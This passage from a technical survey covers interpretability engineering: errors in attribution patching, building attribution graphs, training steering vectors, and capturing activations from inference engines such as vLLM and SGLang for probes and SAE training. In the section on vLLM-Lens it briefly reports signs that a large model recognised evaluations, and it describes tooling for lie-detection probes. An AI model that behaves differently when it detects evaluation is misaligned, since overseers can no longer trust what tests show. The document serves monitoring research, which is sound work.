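Attribution patching is known to be unreliable for attention. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that it misses effects when attention is saturated, meaning that a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token. Suppose a head scores two tokens at 10 and 3. The softmax gives the first a weight of 0.999, and the slope of that weight with respect to its score is about 0.0009. If a patch lowers the score from 10 to 0, the linear estimate predicts that the weight will fall by 0.009, but it actually falls by 0.95. The problem is more severe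 in mixture-of-experts models, because a patch can switch a token to different experts and the gradient doesn't account for the switch.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error of attribution patching in models of up to 9 billion parameters from five families. They found that the error comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. Curvature at the patched component had a correlation of only 0.04 with the curvature of the whole network, and a correction based on it gave errors above 750%.

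The failures differ between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared both kinds of patching in π0.5, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, and found no significant correlation between their results (r = 0.089). Attribution patching predicted that changing directions in the instructions would have the largest positive effect of any change tested, but the measured effect was negative.

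Integrated gradients repair the estimate by averaging the gradient along the path from *a* to *a* + δ:

Δ = ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ) · δ dt

This is exact, and software approximates it with a handful of values of *t*. The number of passes depends on whether the components move along their paths separately or together. Taking ten steps for each of the 3,200 sites separately requires 32,000 forward and backward passes, far more than exact patching would. Zhang and Wang estimate that doing this for every attention head of a model above 8 billion parameters would take about 25 GPU-days per task. Moving all the components together takes ten passes in total. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* uses a variant of this joint method, and *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) averages over seven points for small trained additions to a model's weights, with estimates that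 settle after four. The joint method measures each gradient while the other components are also partly changed, so its result can disagree with a patch of one component alone.

Zhang and Wang propose adding the second term of the Taylor expansion. Differentiating the gradient once more along δ gives the product *H*δ without building *H*, and takes about three times the compute of one backward pass. FlashAttention's standard backward kernels don't support a second differentiation, so this also requires a slower attention implementation. The table gives the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model must identify which of two people a sentence refers to.

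| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

The correction works well on names in two of the three models. It barely helps on facts, and integrated gradients barely help there either, although their estimates should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows. Their 40% error after ten steps suggests that the gradient changes very abruptly along the path or that something other than curvature adds to the error.

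Zhang and Wang count two backward passes to correct one head on one prompt, but patching that head takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. They recommend correcting only the heads that a reliability score flags, but the score's definition contains the same Hessian product, so calculating it takes as much compute as the correction. For single components, it is hard to see when a laboratory would prefer the correction to a real patch.

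A few exact patches may help more. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, and that the error on one set of prompts strongly predicted the error on another. A researcher can therefore patch a sample of components, find the ones that attribution patching gets badly wrong, and measure those directly. The shortlist for real patches should also be long. In one of Zhang and Wang's examples, a GPT-2 head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. A list of 20 heads would have missed it, while a list of 40 would have included it and required 20 more forward passes.

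### Changing the backward pass to build attribution graphs

Attribution patching measures a component's effect on the output. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* introduced attribution graphs, which also show how components affect each other on one prompt. The method builds a version of the model that is linear for that prompt and differentiates it, which avoids attribution patching's linear approximation.

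The method relies on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input through a few active features. A per-layer transcoder predicts the output of one MLP. A cross-layer transcoder also contributes to the MLPs above it, which gives sparser graphs but makes training harder. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe an open implementation, which works roughly as follows:

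1. The software runs the prompt and records the attention weights, the divisors used in normalisation and the active transcoder features.
2. It replaces each MLP with its transcoder and adds an error term equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong, so the model's output stays the same.
3. It holds the attention weights and divisors constant. In PyTorch, `detach()` does this by keeping a tensor's value and blocking its gradient.
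4. For each target feature, it starts a backward pass at that feature's input and stops the gradient at the outputs of earlier MLPs. What remains is the direct effect of each earlier feature, without any detour through the features in between.

With attention weights fixed, attention is just a weighted sum. With its divisor fixed, normalisation is multiplication by a constant. Every feature's value before its own activation function is then a linear function of earlier features, so the gradient gives the effect exactly. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes the connection between a source feature *s* and a target *t* in a form equivalent to this:

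effect of s on t = a_s · (e_tᵀ J d_s)

Here *a_s* is the activation of the source, *d_s* is the direction it writes to the model, *e_t* is the direction the target reads, and *J* is the Jacobian of the frozen model between them. *J* contains the derivative of every output coordinate with respect to every input coordinate, which is 16.8 million entries for each pair of locations in a model as wide as Llama-3.1-8B. The backward pass computes e_tᵀJ without building *J*.

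Each target needs its own backward pass, but these passes can be batched. The package page for *circuit-tracer* 0.5.0, published from a user's copy of the code, lists defaults of up to 7,500 features and 256 targets per batch, or about 30 batched backward passes. Longer prompts have more active features, and the table of connections between features grows faster than their number. *CodeCircuit* (2026) kept 8,192 features on Gemma-2-2B, cut the batch size to 64 and skipped prompts longer than 550 characters.

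The transcoders are often much larger than the model, so Hanna and colleagues leave the half of each transcoder that writes to the model on disk and load it when needed. They recommend a single GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma-2-2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. They tested models of up to 14 billion parameters. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), building a graph took seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter version. The package page also lists transcoders for Gemma-3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but using them requires an experimental backend based on NNsight that is slower and uses more memory.

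The graph is exact only for the frozen model. It can't explain why a head attended to a particular token, because the method treats the attention weights as given. A graph with large error terms also leaves much of the computation unexplained. Hanna and colleagues therefore include tools for testing a graph on the model. For the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", they found features for Texas in Gemma-2-2B, multiplied them by −4 and inserted strong California features. The most likely answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

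*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the model's own MLP neurons instead of using transcoders. Its backward pass treats each nonlinear function as multiplication by a constant, blocks gradients through queries and keys, and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations. Without the halving, multiplying each input by its gradient double-counts products: if an output is *u* times *v*, each factor is credited with *uv*, for a total of 2*uv*. With the halving, the contributions from any layer of the residual stream add up to the logit.

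Their engineering changes show that much of the running time is overhead rather than mathematics. They replaced NNsight with plain hooks, removed points where the CPU waited for the GPU, and computed many gradients from one stored forward pass. They then traced 10,000 prompts through Llama-3.1-8B in about six hours on four H100 GPUs, or about 9 GPU-seconds per prompt.

### Training a steering vector

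A researcher can train a steering vector by gradient descent instead of averaging and subtracting activations. The training code is nearly the same as the code with the zeros. For instance, it adds a vector *v* of 4,096 numbers after layer 16, runs the model on a text that shows the desired behaviour, and measures how improbable that text is under the model. The backward pass computes the gradient with respect to *v*, and an optimiser adjusts *v* while the model's weights stay frozen.

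The vector, its gradient and the state of Adam, a common optimiser, take 64 KB together. For a batch of eight texts with 512 tokens each, the stored activations from the 16 layers above the vector take about 8 GB, and the logits add 2 GB in 32-bit precision. The layers below the vector need no stored activations, and their output for a given text never changes, so the software can compute it once per text and start every later pass at layer 17. The vector should stay in 32-bit precision during training because the 16-bit format bfloat16 rounds away any update smaller than about 0.4% of a number's value.

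Gradient descent will use any route that lowers the loss, including ones the model rarely uses. *Whose Effect Is It?* studied a related case, in which researchers swap only the part of an activation that lies along learned directions between runs. The part of the effect that left the intended route ran largely through the attention weights at the position where the model gives its answer. When the researchers swapped whole activations instead, 90% of the effect remained after they froze the attention weights. A trained vector can therefore show that a direction can cause a behaviour without showing that the model normally produces the behaviour that way. Limiting the vector's length and testing it on unseen prompts reduces the risk that it relies on an unusual route, but doesn't remove it.

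### Why inference engines can't usually do this

vLLM and SGLang, another widely used engine, are built for forward passes only. They run the model with gradient tracking switched off, so PyTorch keeps no record for a backward pass to follow. Switching it on would not be enough, because many of their fast GPU routines have no backward version. These include attention over a paged KV cache, fused normalisation and multiplication by weights in compressed 4-bit or 8-bit formats. Some routines also write results over their inputs, which destroys values that the derivatives need.

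The KV cache is another obstacle because it stores values without a record of the operations that produced them. Even if a decode step supported gradients, they would stop at the cache and never reach the residual stream at earlier tokens. Differentiating through a whole answer therefore requires processing the prompt and answer together in one forward pass.

NNsight supports both gradients and vLLM, but NDIF's vLLM example only reads logits, and its gradient example runs on an ordinary PyTorch model. In practice, researchers generate text with an inference engine, then load the same weights in ordinary PyTorch for the backward passes. Arora and colleagues trace circuits in plain PyTorch with hooks, and use vLLM to run the models that write and score descriptions of those circuits.

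### Models split over several GPUs

The simplest way to fit a larger model is to put different layers on different GPUs. PyTorch records the transfers between them and reverses them in the backward pass, so hooks work as before, provided any added tensor is on the same GPU as its layer. Arora and colleagues used this method, through a setting in Hugging Face's Transformers library, to trace circuits in Qwen3 32B. The method wastes computing power because only one GPU works at a time on a single batch.

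Tensor parallelism keeps all the GPUs busy, but its backward pass needs more care. Each GPU holds a slice of every layer, and the GPUs add up their partial results at the end of a block. In the backward pass, they must also add up their partial gradients at the start of the block. Code written for inference doesn't need this second sum and may omit it. Without it, each GPU can return a gradient that has the right shape but contains only that GPU's share, without raising an error.

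Training software offers a third method, in which each GPU stores a fraction of the weights, fetches the rest one layer at a time and processes its own prompts. Each GPU then has complete activations, which suits hooks. But each GPU must receive nearly all the weights during the forward pass and again during the backward pass, about 140 GB each time for a 70-billion-parameter model.

Companies train models with hundreds of billions of parameters, so backward passes at that size are possible. By the estimates above, eight 80 GB GPUs holding a 70-billion-parameter model with frozen weights would have room for the stored activations of roughly 25,000 tokens. Measurements from interpretability work are scarcer. Qwen3 32B is the largest model of stated size among the gradient experiments described here. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe an interface that includes gradients and a service that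 splits Llama-3.1-405B by tensor parallelism, but their main speed tests time loading, inference and activation patching, not backward passes.

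## How are activations read out of a fast inference engine?

Reading activations needs only forward passes, which inference engines run much faster than ordinary PyTorch code does. vLLM is about ten times faster than Hugging Face's Transformers library, according to the team behind vLLM-Lens, a tool for capturing activations in vLLM. vLLM runs the model as PyTorch modules, so with CUDA graphs switched off, a researcher can attach a forward hook to a layer inside it. But the engine arranges its tensors for speed, so the hook receives activations for tokens from unrelated requests in one block, for pieces of documents, and for tokens that the engine later discards. Most of the difficulty is matching each row to its token and request.

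### Several requests in one tensor

Ordinary PyTorch code gives each prompt its own entry in a batch and pads the shorter ones. With continuous batching, the engine joins the tokens of all live requests end to end into one "super sequence" (Gordic's term) and picks a new set of requests for every pass. Position indices and attention masks stop tokens from attending to other requests. vLLM's scheduler handles decode requests first and fills the rest of a fixed token budget with prefill, so one pass can contain both.

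Suppose Llama-3.1-8B runs one pass on three requests. Request A is halfway through its answer and contributes one token. B and C are new prompts of five and four tokens. The activation tensor after any layer has 10 rows of 4,096 numbers, and nothing in it marks where a request begins. vLLM stores the boundaries in a separate tensor called `query_start_loc`, here [0, 1, 6, 10]. It stores the order of the requests in `req_ids`, here [A, B, C].

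| Request | Phase | Start and end | Rows | Row of its last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Decode | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Prefill | 1, 6 | 1 to 5 | 5 |
| C | Prefill | 6, 10 | 6 to 9 | 9 |

A simplified hook can use these boundaries to sort the rows:

```python
def capture(module, inputs, output):
    mlp_out, residual = output
    stream = mlp_out + residual
    for i, req in enumerate(req_ids):
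        start, end = query_start_loc[i], query_start_loc[i + 1]
        saved[req].append(stream[start:end].cpu())
```

The first two lines are needed because vLLM's Llama layers return the MLP's output and the rest of the residual stream as separate tensors, which a fast GPU routine adds at the start of the next layer. A hook that saves only the first tensor mislabels the MLP's output as the full residual stream.

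Indexing habits from padded batches also cause silent errors. In ordinary PyTorch, `stream[:, -1]` selects the last token of every prompt. Here the tensor has only two axes, so the same expression selects the last of the 4,096 coordinates for all ten tokens. The boundaries between requests don't show each row's position in its text either. A's single row might be at position 57, so the software should save the engine's position indices along with the activations.

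### Documents in pieces

vLLM limits the number of new tokens a request can add to one pass, so that a long prompt doesn't hold up everyone else. This is chunked prefill. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, a 5,000-token document takes three passes, of 2,048, 2,048 and 904 tokens, and samples its first new token only after the third. The hook above copes with this because it appends each piece to a list. If it assigned the rows to `saved[req]` instead, it would keep only the last 904. A probe that averages over the whole document has to wait for the last piece.

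Appending can also fail when the KV cache runs out of space. vLLM may then evict a low-priority request, free its cache and recompute it later, so the hook runs on the same tokens twice and saves both copies. Software that stores each row by its token position avoids this because the second copy replaces the first.

### Tokens the engine skips

Chunked prefill scatters activations, and prefix caching stops the engine from computing some of them at all. Many prompts start with the same text, such as a system prompt or a set of worked examples. Gordic explains that vLLM finds these repeats by dividing each prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and giving each complete block a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash. Matching hashes therefore mean that all the text up to that point matches. vLLM reuses the stored keys and values for the matching blocks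 and starts the forward pass after them.

If 1,000 prompts share a 100-token instruction and each adds 20 tokens of its own, the first prompt produces 120 rows of activations. The instruction fills six complete 16-token cache blocks, and later prompts reuse those 96 tokens, so each produces only 24 rows. Code that treats row 0 as the first token will mislabel every row of the later prompts. Averages over each prompt's rows also aren't comparable, because only the first prompt's average includes the 96 reused tokens. A probe that reads only the last token is unaffected.

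A user commenting on SGLang's *[FIX] fix wrong indexing for hidden states when prefix-cache take effect* (2025) reported an extreme case of this. When they sent the same request to QwQ-32B several times, the prompt's hidden states shrank to a single row.

The simplest fix is to turn off prefix caching, which vLLM enables by default, by setting `enable_prefix_caching=False`. In the example above, this raises the prefill work from about 24,000 tokens to 120,000. On a busy server, using a cache salt takes less compute. The salt is an optional value that vLLM mixes into the first block's hash, so only requests with the same salt can share blocks. A researcher who gives each captured request a unique salt gets every activation, while other users keep their cache.

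The software can also store the activations of cached tokens. LMCache, a library that stores KV caches outside the GPU, has an optional pool in CPU memory for them. According to LMCache's *Hidden states*, this pool is separate from the one for keys and values, so storing hidden states never evicts keys or values.

### Tokens the engine discards

Speculative decoding speeds up generation by checking several proposed tokens in one pass of the large model. The proposals come from a small draft model or a method that needs even less compute. With three proposals, a decode request contributes four rows: one for the latest confirmed token and one for each proposal. If the large model accepts the first proposal and rejects the second, the first two rows belong to the final text and the other two belong to a discarded continuation.

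The hook can't separate these rows because it runs before the model computes the logits used to accept or reject proposals. The software has to hold all four rows until the engine has accepted or rejected the proposals, then drop the rejected rows.

Early scheduling has a similar effect. To keep the GPU busy, the engine can prepare the next pass before the CPU has processed the latest token. If that token ends the answer, the engine may already be running an extra pass for a finished request. vLLM's developers expected to make early scheduling the default in the release after version 0.11.1.

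Counting the rows reveals this surplus. The last generated token normally doesn't go back through the model, so a 20-token prompt with a 5-token answer should give 24 rows. More than 24 means the tool has kept discarded tokens or duplicates, and fewer means the engine skipped some tokens.

### Which GPU has the complete vector?

Large models add another question, because several GPUs share the work. With tensor parallelism on four GPUs, each one holds 8 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 attention heads and 3,584 of the 14,336 neurons in every layer. A GPU multiplies its own neurons *h* by its own part of the narrowing matrix *W*. The result has the full 4,096 numbers but only a share of their value. The MLP's true output is the sum over all four:

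MLP output = W₁h₁ + W₂h₂ + W₃h₃ + W₄h₄

An all-reduce, a communication step between the GPUs, computes this sum and gives every GPU a copy. All four then have the same residual stream, so the software needs to save only one copy. A vector saved before the all-reduce would look like an activation but would be only one GPU's part of the sum.

Neurons and attention heads stay divided among the four GPUs. The three neurons that turned "truth" into "lie", numbers 394, 5490 and 8929, are on three different GPUs. Neuron 5490 is number 1906 on its GPU. Code that reads neurons must either gather the slices from all four GPUs or convert each neuron's overall number into a GPU and a number on that GPU.

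Engines use three other ways to divide the work, and often combine them.

| Method | What each GPU holds | Where to read the residual stream | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Any one GPU, after the all-reduce | Saving a partial sum |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | The GPU that runs the chosen layer | Attaching every hook to the first GPU |
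| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in each mixture-of-experts layer | After the layer has combined the experts' outputs | Treating one expert's input as the whole batch |
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model, sometimes without all the experts | The copy that served the request | Recording filler passes |

With vLLM's data parallelism, copies of a mixture-of-experts model may share experts and so have to run in step. Gordic explains that if one copy has work, vLLM makes the idle ones run a dummy pass. A hook also fires on these passes, whose tokens belong to no request.

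Gordic also explains that models too big for one machine usually use tensor parallelism within each machine, where the connections are fastest, and pipeline parallelism between machines, because it sends less data. For a model on four machines with four GPUs each, a tool therefore has to read activations from one GPU per machine and then combine them across layers.

Engine developers keep changing these arrangements. In November 2026, vLLM (2026) announced prefill that divides tokens between GPUs for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and an all-reduce fused with the surrounding operations for Inkling 2 Small. If each GPU processes only some of the tokens, one GPU may no longer have every row, so a tool that reads from a single GPU would need retesting.

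### vLLM-Lens

The UK AI Security Institute released vLLM-Lens in April 2026. Its developers wanted to study the largest open models, partly because other researchers had found signs that Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, recognised evaluations, and had not found such signs in smaller models. Researchers commonly generated text in vLLM and then reloaded the model in Transformers to read its activations, which was slow.

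vLLM-Lens is a plugin, so users install it next to vLLM and don't have to modify the engine. Cooney (2026), in *vLLM-lens*, describes three points at which it steps in:

1. **The request.** The user names the layers in the request's sampling parameters. The plugin catches the call to `generate`, reads this option and attaches PyTorch hooks in the worker processes, of which vLLM typically runs one per GPU.
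2. **The forward pass.** Each hook uses `query_start_loc` and `req_ids` to find the rows of the requests that asked for activations. The first GPU in each tensor-parallel group copies these rows to CPU memory and compresses them without loss.
3. **The response.** Before vLLM returns the text, the plugin collects the activations from the workers, trims the rows that early scheduling added and attaches the rest to the response.

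To get the residual stream at layer 16 for one prompt, the user writes:

```python
params = SamplingParams(
    temperature=0.0, max_tokens=1,
    extra_args={"output_residual_stream": [16]},
)
```

Requests in the same batch can specify different layers or none. The plugin also works with Inspect, a framework for AI evaluations. An evaluation can therefore score a model's answer and run a lie-detection probe on the activations that produced it, without loading the model twice.

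vLLM-Lens's main restriction is that it handles only the residual stream. To read anything else, such as MLP neurons, users have to edit the plugin's source code. Cooney suggests NNsight or TransformerLens for those who need more flexibility. He doesn't discuss prefix caching, so the number of activation rows is worth checking against the number of tokens.

### How much faster is it?

The developers compared vLLM-Lens with other tools on one GPU. They took 1,000 prompts from Alpaca, a set of written instructions, generated a completion for each with OPT-30B, an older Meta model, and saved the residual stream at one layer for every token. vLLM-Lens was:

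- 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face Transformers
- 10.6 times faster than NNsight's vLLM version (0.6.3)
- 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens
- about 20% slower than plain vLLM with no activations saved

Most of the advantage over Transformers comes from vLLM. By these figures, plain vLLM would be about ten times faster than Transformers, and the plugin loses a fifth of that speed. The result for TransformerLens differs from an earlier comparison, which found that PyTorch libraries patched larger models at nearly the same speed, because the earlier comparison timed single passes on 32 sentences. In this one, a library that needs more memory has to use smaller batches, which slows down a run of 1,000 completions. The developers started each PyTorch tool at a batch size of 512 and halved it until the run fitted in memory.

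The 10.6-fold lead over NNsight is out of date. The vLLM-Lens developers traced most of it to faults that a later NNsight change addressed. In a provisional test with that change, NNsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and took 1.9 times as long on four. The developers also warn that they ran every test on Isambard, the computing cluster on which they had tuned vLLM-Lens. But they expect a larger advantage in real audits, where some requests in a batch need probes, others need steering and the rest need neither.

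For larger models, they timed an evaluation of three lie-detection probes on 371 samples, using machines with four H100 GPUs each.

| Model | Parameters | Machines | GPUs used (pipeline × tensor) | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 1 | 2 (1 × 2) | 1:58 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 billion | 1 | 4 (1 × 4) | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 4 | 16 (4 × 4) | 3:22 |
| GLM-5, 8-bit | 745 billion | 5 | 20 (5 × 4) | 5:43 |
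| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 4 | 16 (4 × 4) | 4:26 |

At this rate, Kimi K2.5 processes about 84 samples a minute, which is fast enough for everyday experiments. The developers give no times for plain vLLM on this task, so the table doesn't show how much the plugin slows a large model. The table also doesn't include any rival tools. The developers tried NNsight's vLLM version on several machines, but it ran out of memory with more than about 100 samples, even on small models.

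### NNsight on vLLM

NNsight's strength is flexibility. A researcher loads the model through a `VLLM` class and then writes the same kind of tracing block as for an ordinary PyTorch model. The code below, adapted from NDIF's example, saves the logits at each generation step:

```python
lm = VLLM("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B", dispatch=True, tensor_parallel_size=1)

with lm.trace("The truth is the", max_tokens=3, temperature=0.0) as run:
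    scores = list().save()
    for _ in run.iter[:]:
        scores.append(lm.logits.output)
```

NNsight's vLLM integration suits experiments that need custom code inside the forward pass, whereas vLLM-Lens offers a short list of fixed operations. But according to the vLLM-Lens developers, in April 2026 NNsight's integration didn't support pipeline parallelism, had only recently gained tensor parallelism, and worked with only one vLLM release, 0.15.1.

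Being tied to one release is a handicap because vLLM changes quickly. The release notes for *v0.29.0*, from September 2026, list 594 changes by 277 contributors. One change gives every model a new default "model runner", the component that prepares the inputs and runs the forward pass. New models often need a recent vLLM version, so a researcher whose tool supports only an old one may have to wait to study them. vLLM-Lens relies on internal details such as `query_start_loc` and could also break when they change.

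### A system built on DeepSpeed

In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) use DeepSpeed, a Microsoft library for running models on many GPUs, instead of vLLM. They designed their system for the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to an activation from an earlier layer. The result shows which token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

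Their system generates an answer with tensor parallelism and a KV cache. At each step, wrappers around the layers save the newest token's activation in up to three places: after attention, after the MLP and at the end of the layer. The system converts these activations into logits only when the answer is complete, and it keeps only the most likely tokens. For Llama-3.1-70B and a 1,500-token answer, one of the three places takes:

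1,500 tokens × 80 layers × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 2 GB

Saving full logits at every layer would take about 31 GB instead, so it makes sense to store the activations and wait.

Desai and colleagues claim in their abstract up to 41 times the throughput and one-seventh of the activation memory of a baseline. The baseline is their own reimplementation of LogitLens4LLMs, a tool that runs the model again for every layer it inspects. On the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, the baseline took 166 seconds to generate 100 tokens, compared with 4 seconds for the new system. Most of the speedup therefore comes from not repeating the forward pass for each layer, and an ordinary PyTorch hook on each layer would also avoid that repetition. None of the paper's tables shows the sevenfold memory saving.

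There are other reasons to treat the paper's reported results with caution. The baseline ran on one GPU according to the text, but both systems ran on four according to the table's caption. Another caption still contains a reminder to replace dummy values with measured results. The abstract gives speeds of 20 to 100 tokens per second, but the highest speed in the tables is under 30.

The system also handles one request at a time. It averaged 23 tokens per second on the 8-billion-parameter model and 21 on the 70-billion one, which suggests that its speed depends on fixed overhead rather than model size. It could help a researcher examine a single long answer from a 70-billion-parameter model on four workstation GPUs. For large datasets, an engine with continuous batching is a better choice.

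### Extraction built into the engine

vLLM has had its own way to save activations since version 0.18.0. The developers built it for speculative decoding, because the best draft models take the large model's hidden states as input and need many examples of them for training. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that draft-model developers previously had to choose between slow generation in Transformers and heavy patches to vLLM that each update could break.

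The design reuses parts that the engine already had:

1. vLLM loads a dummy draft model and sends it the hidden states from the chosen layers, just as it would for a real one.
2. The dummy model has a fake attention layer with its own KV cache. It computes nothing and writes the hidden states straight into that cache.
3. A connector, the component that normally moves KV caches between machines, saves the contents to a file. The response contains the file's path.

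This works because a hidden state, like a key or a value, depends only on its token and the text before it. vLLM can therefore store all three in the same kind of blocks. When a new prompt matches a cached prefix, the prefix's hidden states are already stored, so prefix caching no longer leaves gaps in the extracted activations.

Saved activations take up GPU memory. In Llama-3.1-8B, each saved layer adds 8 KB per token to the 128 KB of KV cache. The same memory therefore holds a fifth fewer tokens when four layers are saved and only a third as many when all 32 are, so the engine can serve fewer requests at once.

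Schmitt-Ulms chose to save activations to files because they are too large for a normal response. Four layers of Qwen3-8B on an 8,000-token text come to 268 MB. vLLM-Lens instead returns activations in the response as base64 text, which takes up a third more space than the raw bytes. This is convenient for a probe that reads one layer of a short conversation, but much less so for long documents. For servers, vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* recommends writing the files to a folder held in memory and deleting them soon after use.

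The operator picks the layers when starting the server, so individual requests can't change them. By default, vLLM saves activations only for the prompt's tokens. To save them for the answer's tokens too, the user can generate the answer first and send it back as part of a prompt with `max_tokens=1`, or, in later versions, set `include_output_tokens`.

It is less clear whether this works with chunked prefill. Schmitt-Ulms says the design supports it, but vLLM's documentation warns that the two are incompatible. The example for vLLM 0.22.0 switches chunked prefill off, while a later version of the example omits that setting but keeps the warning. Switching it off is the safe choice, but each document then has to fit into a single pass.

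vLLM 0.22.0 extended the feature to models that mix several kinds of attention, and version 0.29.0 made it work with the new model runner. At first, the feature ran only on a single machine, with tensor or data parallelism. By September 2026, vLLM's developers had trained a draft model for Kimi K3 across several machines, using Speculators, their library for training draft models, and Mooncake, a system for moving cached data.

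SGLang has a simpler option. If the operator starts the server with `--enable-return-hidden-states` and a request sets `return_hidden_states=True`, the response contains the values as lists of numbers. Besides the single-row problem, a 2025 bug report describes SGLang assigning the prompt activations of a batch to the wrong requests, although a batch of one worked correctly. Users can check for this by sending the same prompts one at a time and in a batch, then comparing the results. Goodfire, which needed billions of activations, modified its own copy of SGLang instead.

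### Reading more than the residual stream

vLLM-Lens and vLLM's built-in feature both stop at the residual stream. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, present DMI-Lib, which can also save queries, keys, values, head outputs, MLP activations and logits. Users add two lines to the model's code for each tensor they want. A GPU routine copies the tensor into a separate buffer, and the CPU empties the buffer while the model carries on.

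Yu and colleagues measured a slowdown of 0.4% to 6.8% for offline batch processing, and about 6% on average for an online server under moderate load. These slowdowns look much smaller than the 20% for vLLM-Lens, but the comparison is rough because the two teams used different models and tasks.

Data volume soon becomes the limit. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, a comparison by DMI-Lib's developers, counts 37 saved tensors per request for vLLM's built-in feature on Qwen3-4B. It counts about 438 per forward pass for DMI-Lib's fullest setting, or roughly 13 times as many numbers per token. For Llama-3.1-8B at 20,000 tokens per second, the residual stream from every layer is about 5 GB per second. Thirteen times that is 68 GB per second, slightly more than the link between an H100 and the CPU can carry. When the buffer fills, DMI-Lib either makes the model wait or drops the data for some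 requests, depending on the user's settings.

Saving a tensor can also change the model's output slightly. On Qwen3-0.6B, Yu and colleagues found that saving most tensors left the output bit-for-bit identical, but in 16-bit precision, saving queries and keys changed it. Saving them forces the GPU to write out rounded values that it would otherwise pass to the next operation at higher precision.

Even DMI-Lib cannot read attention weights when the model uses FlashAttention, but a researcher can save the queries and keys and recompute the weights for a few heads after the run.

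## How are billions of activations collected and stored?

To train an SAE on billions of activations, the software must capture the right tensor, move the vectors off the GPU without stalling the model, store them, and later supply them to the training code in random order.

### One layer of Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire describes the whole route from GPU to disk for the activations it collected from Kimi K2 Thinking. The company wanted the residual stream at one layer for 3 billion tokens, which is roughly half of English Wikipedia by its count. Its engineers modified SGLang rather than vLLM because they expected to change less code.

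The engineers also avoided some work by running only finished texts through the model, which required only prefill. CUDA graphs mostly speed up decode, so they switched the graphs off instead of making the capture code compatible with them. They saved more work by reading the residual stream after the all-reduce, when one GPU already had the complete vector.

The simplest capture code would copy each tensor to the CPU and write it to disk before the model continued. At the speed Goodfire reached, a forward pass over 8,192 tokens takes about 0.6 seconds and produces 117 MB of activations at the chosen layer. A 50 GB/s link to the CPU can move them in about 2 milliseconds, but compressing and writing them at 500 MB/s takes about 0.23 seconds, which would make the pass 40% longer.

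Even the short copy delays the run by more than its 2 milliseconds if the CPU waits for it. The CPU normally queues GPU operations in advance, but it queues nothing while it waits, so the GPU runs out of work. The model's eight GPUs exchange partial results in every layer, so a delay on one also holds up the other seven.

### From the GPU to the disk

Goodfire splits the job into steps that can run at different speeds:

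1. **Copy to a staging buffer.** The engine will soon reuse the memory that holds the activation, so the software first copies the tensor to another place on the same GPU. This is fast because the data never leaves GPU memory. The software reserves the staging memory in advance, since requesting new memory during a pass causes delays.
2. **Queue a small record.** The CPU adds an entry to a ring buffer, a fixed set of slots that it uses in rotation. The entry contains a reference to the staged tensor, information about its tokens and a CUDA event. The event is a marker in the GPU's queue of operations, placed just after the copy. The main thread can then go back to running the model.
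3. **Transfer to the CPU.** A second CPU thread waits until the GPU reaches the event, which means that the staging copy is complete. It then transfers the tensor to pinned memory, which the operating system can't move or swap to disk. The GPU can write to pinned memory directly while the CPU does other work.
4. **Write to disk.** A writer thread sorts the rows by document, compresses them and saves them.

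The code below sketches the first three steps in PyTorch. It is an illustration, not Goodfire's code.

```python
# During the forward pass, on one GPU
slot = free_slots.get()
n = stream.shape[0]
staging[slot][:n].copy_(stream)
ready = torch.cuda.Event()
ready.record()
ring.put((slot, n, ready, batch_info))

# In a separate CPU thread
slot, n, ready, batch_info = ring.get()
ready.synchronize()
page = free_pinned.get()
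with torch.cuda.stream(copy_stream):
    pinned[page][:n].copy_(staging[slot][:n], non_blocking=True)
copy_stream.synchronize()
free_slots.put(slot)
to_writer.put((page, n, batch_info))
```

`batch_info` must be a copy of the engine's metadata, because the engine overwrites the original when it prepares the next batch. If the disk falls behind for long enough, no staging slot is free and the first line makes the model wait. Larger buffers only postpone this. Goodfire's pipeline produces about 200 MB per second on each eight-GPU machine, so 2 GB of pinned memory would cover a ten-second interruption in disk writes.

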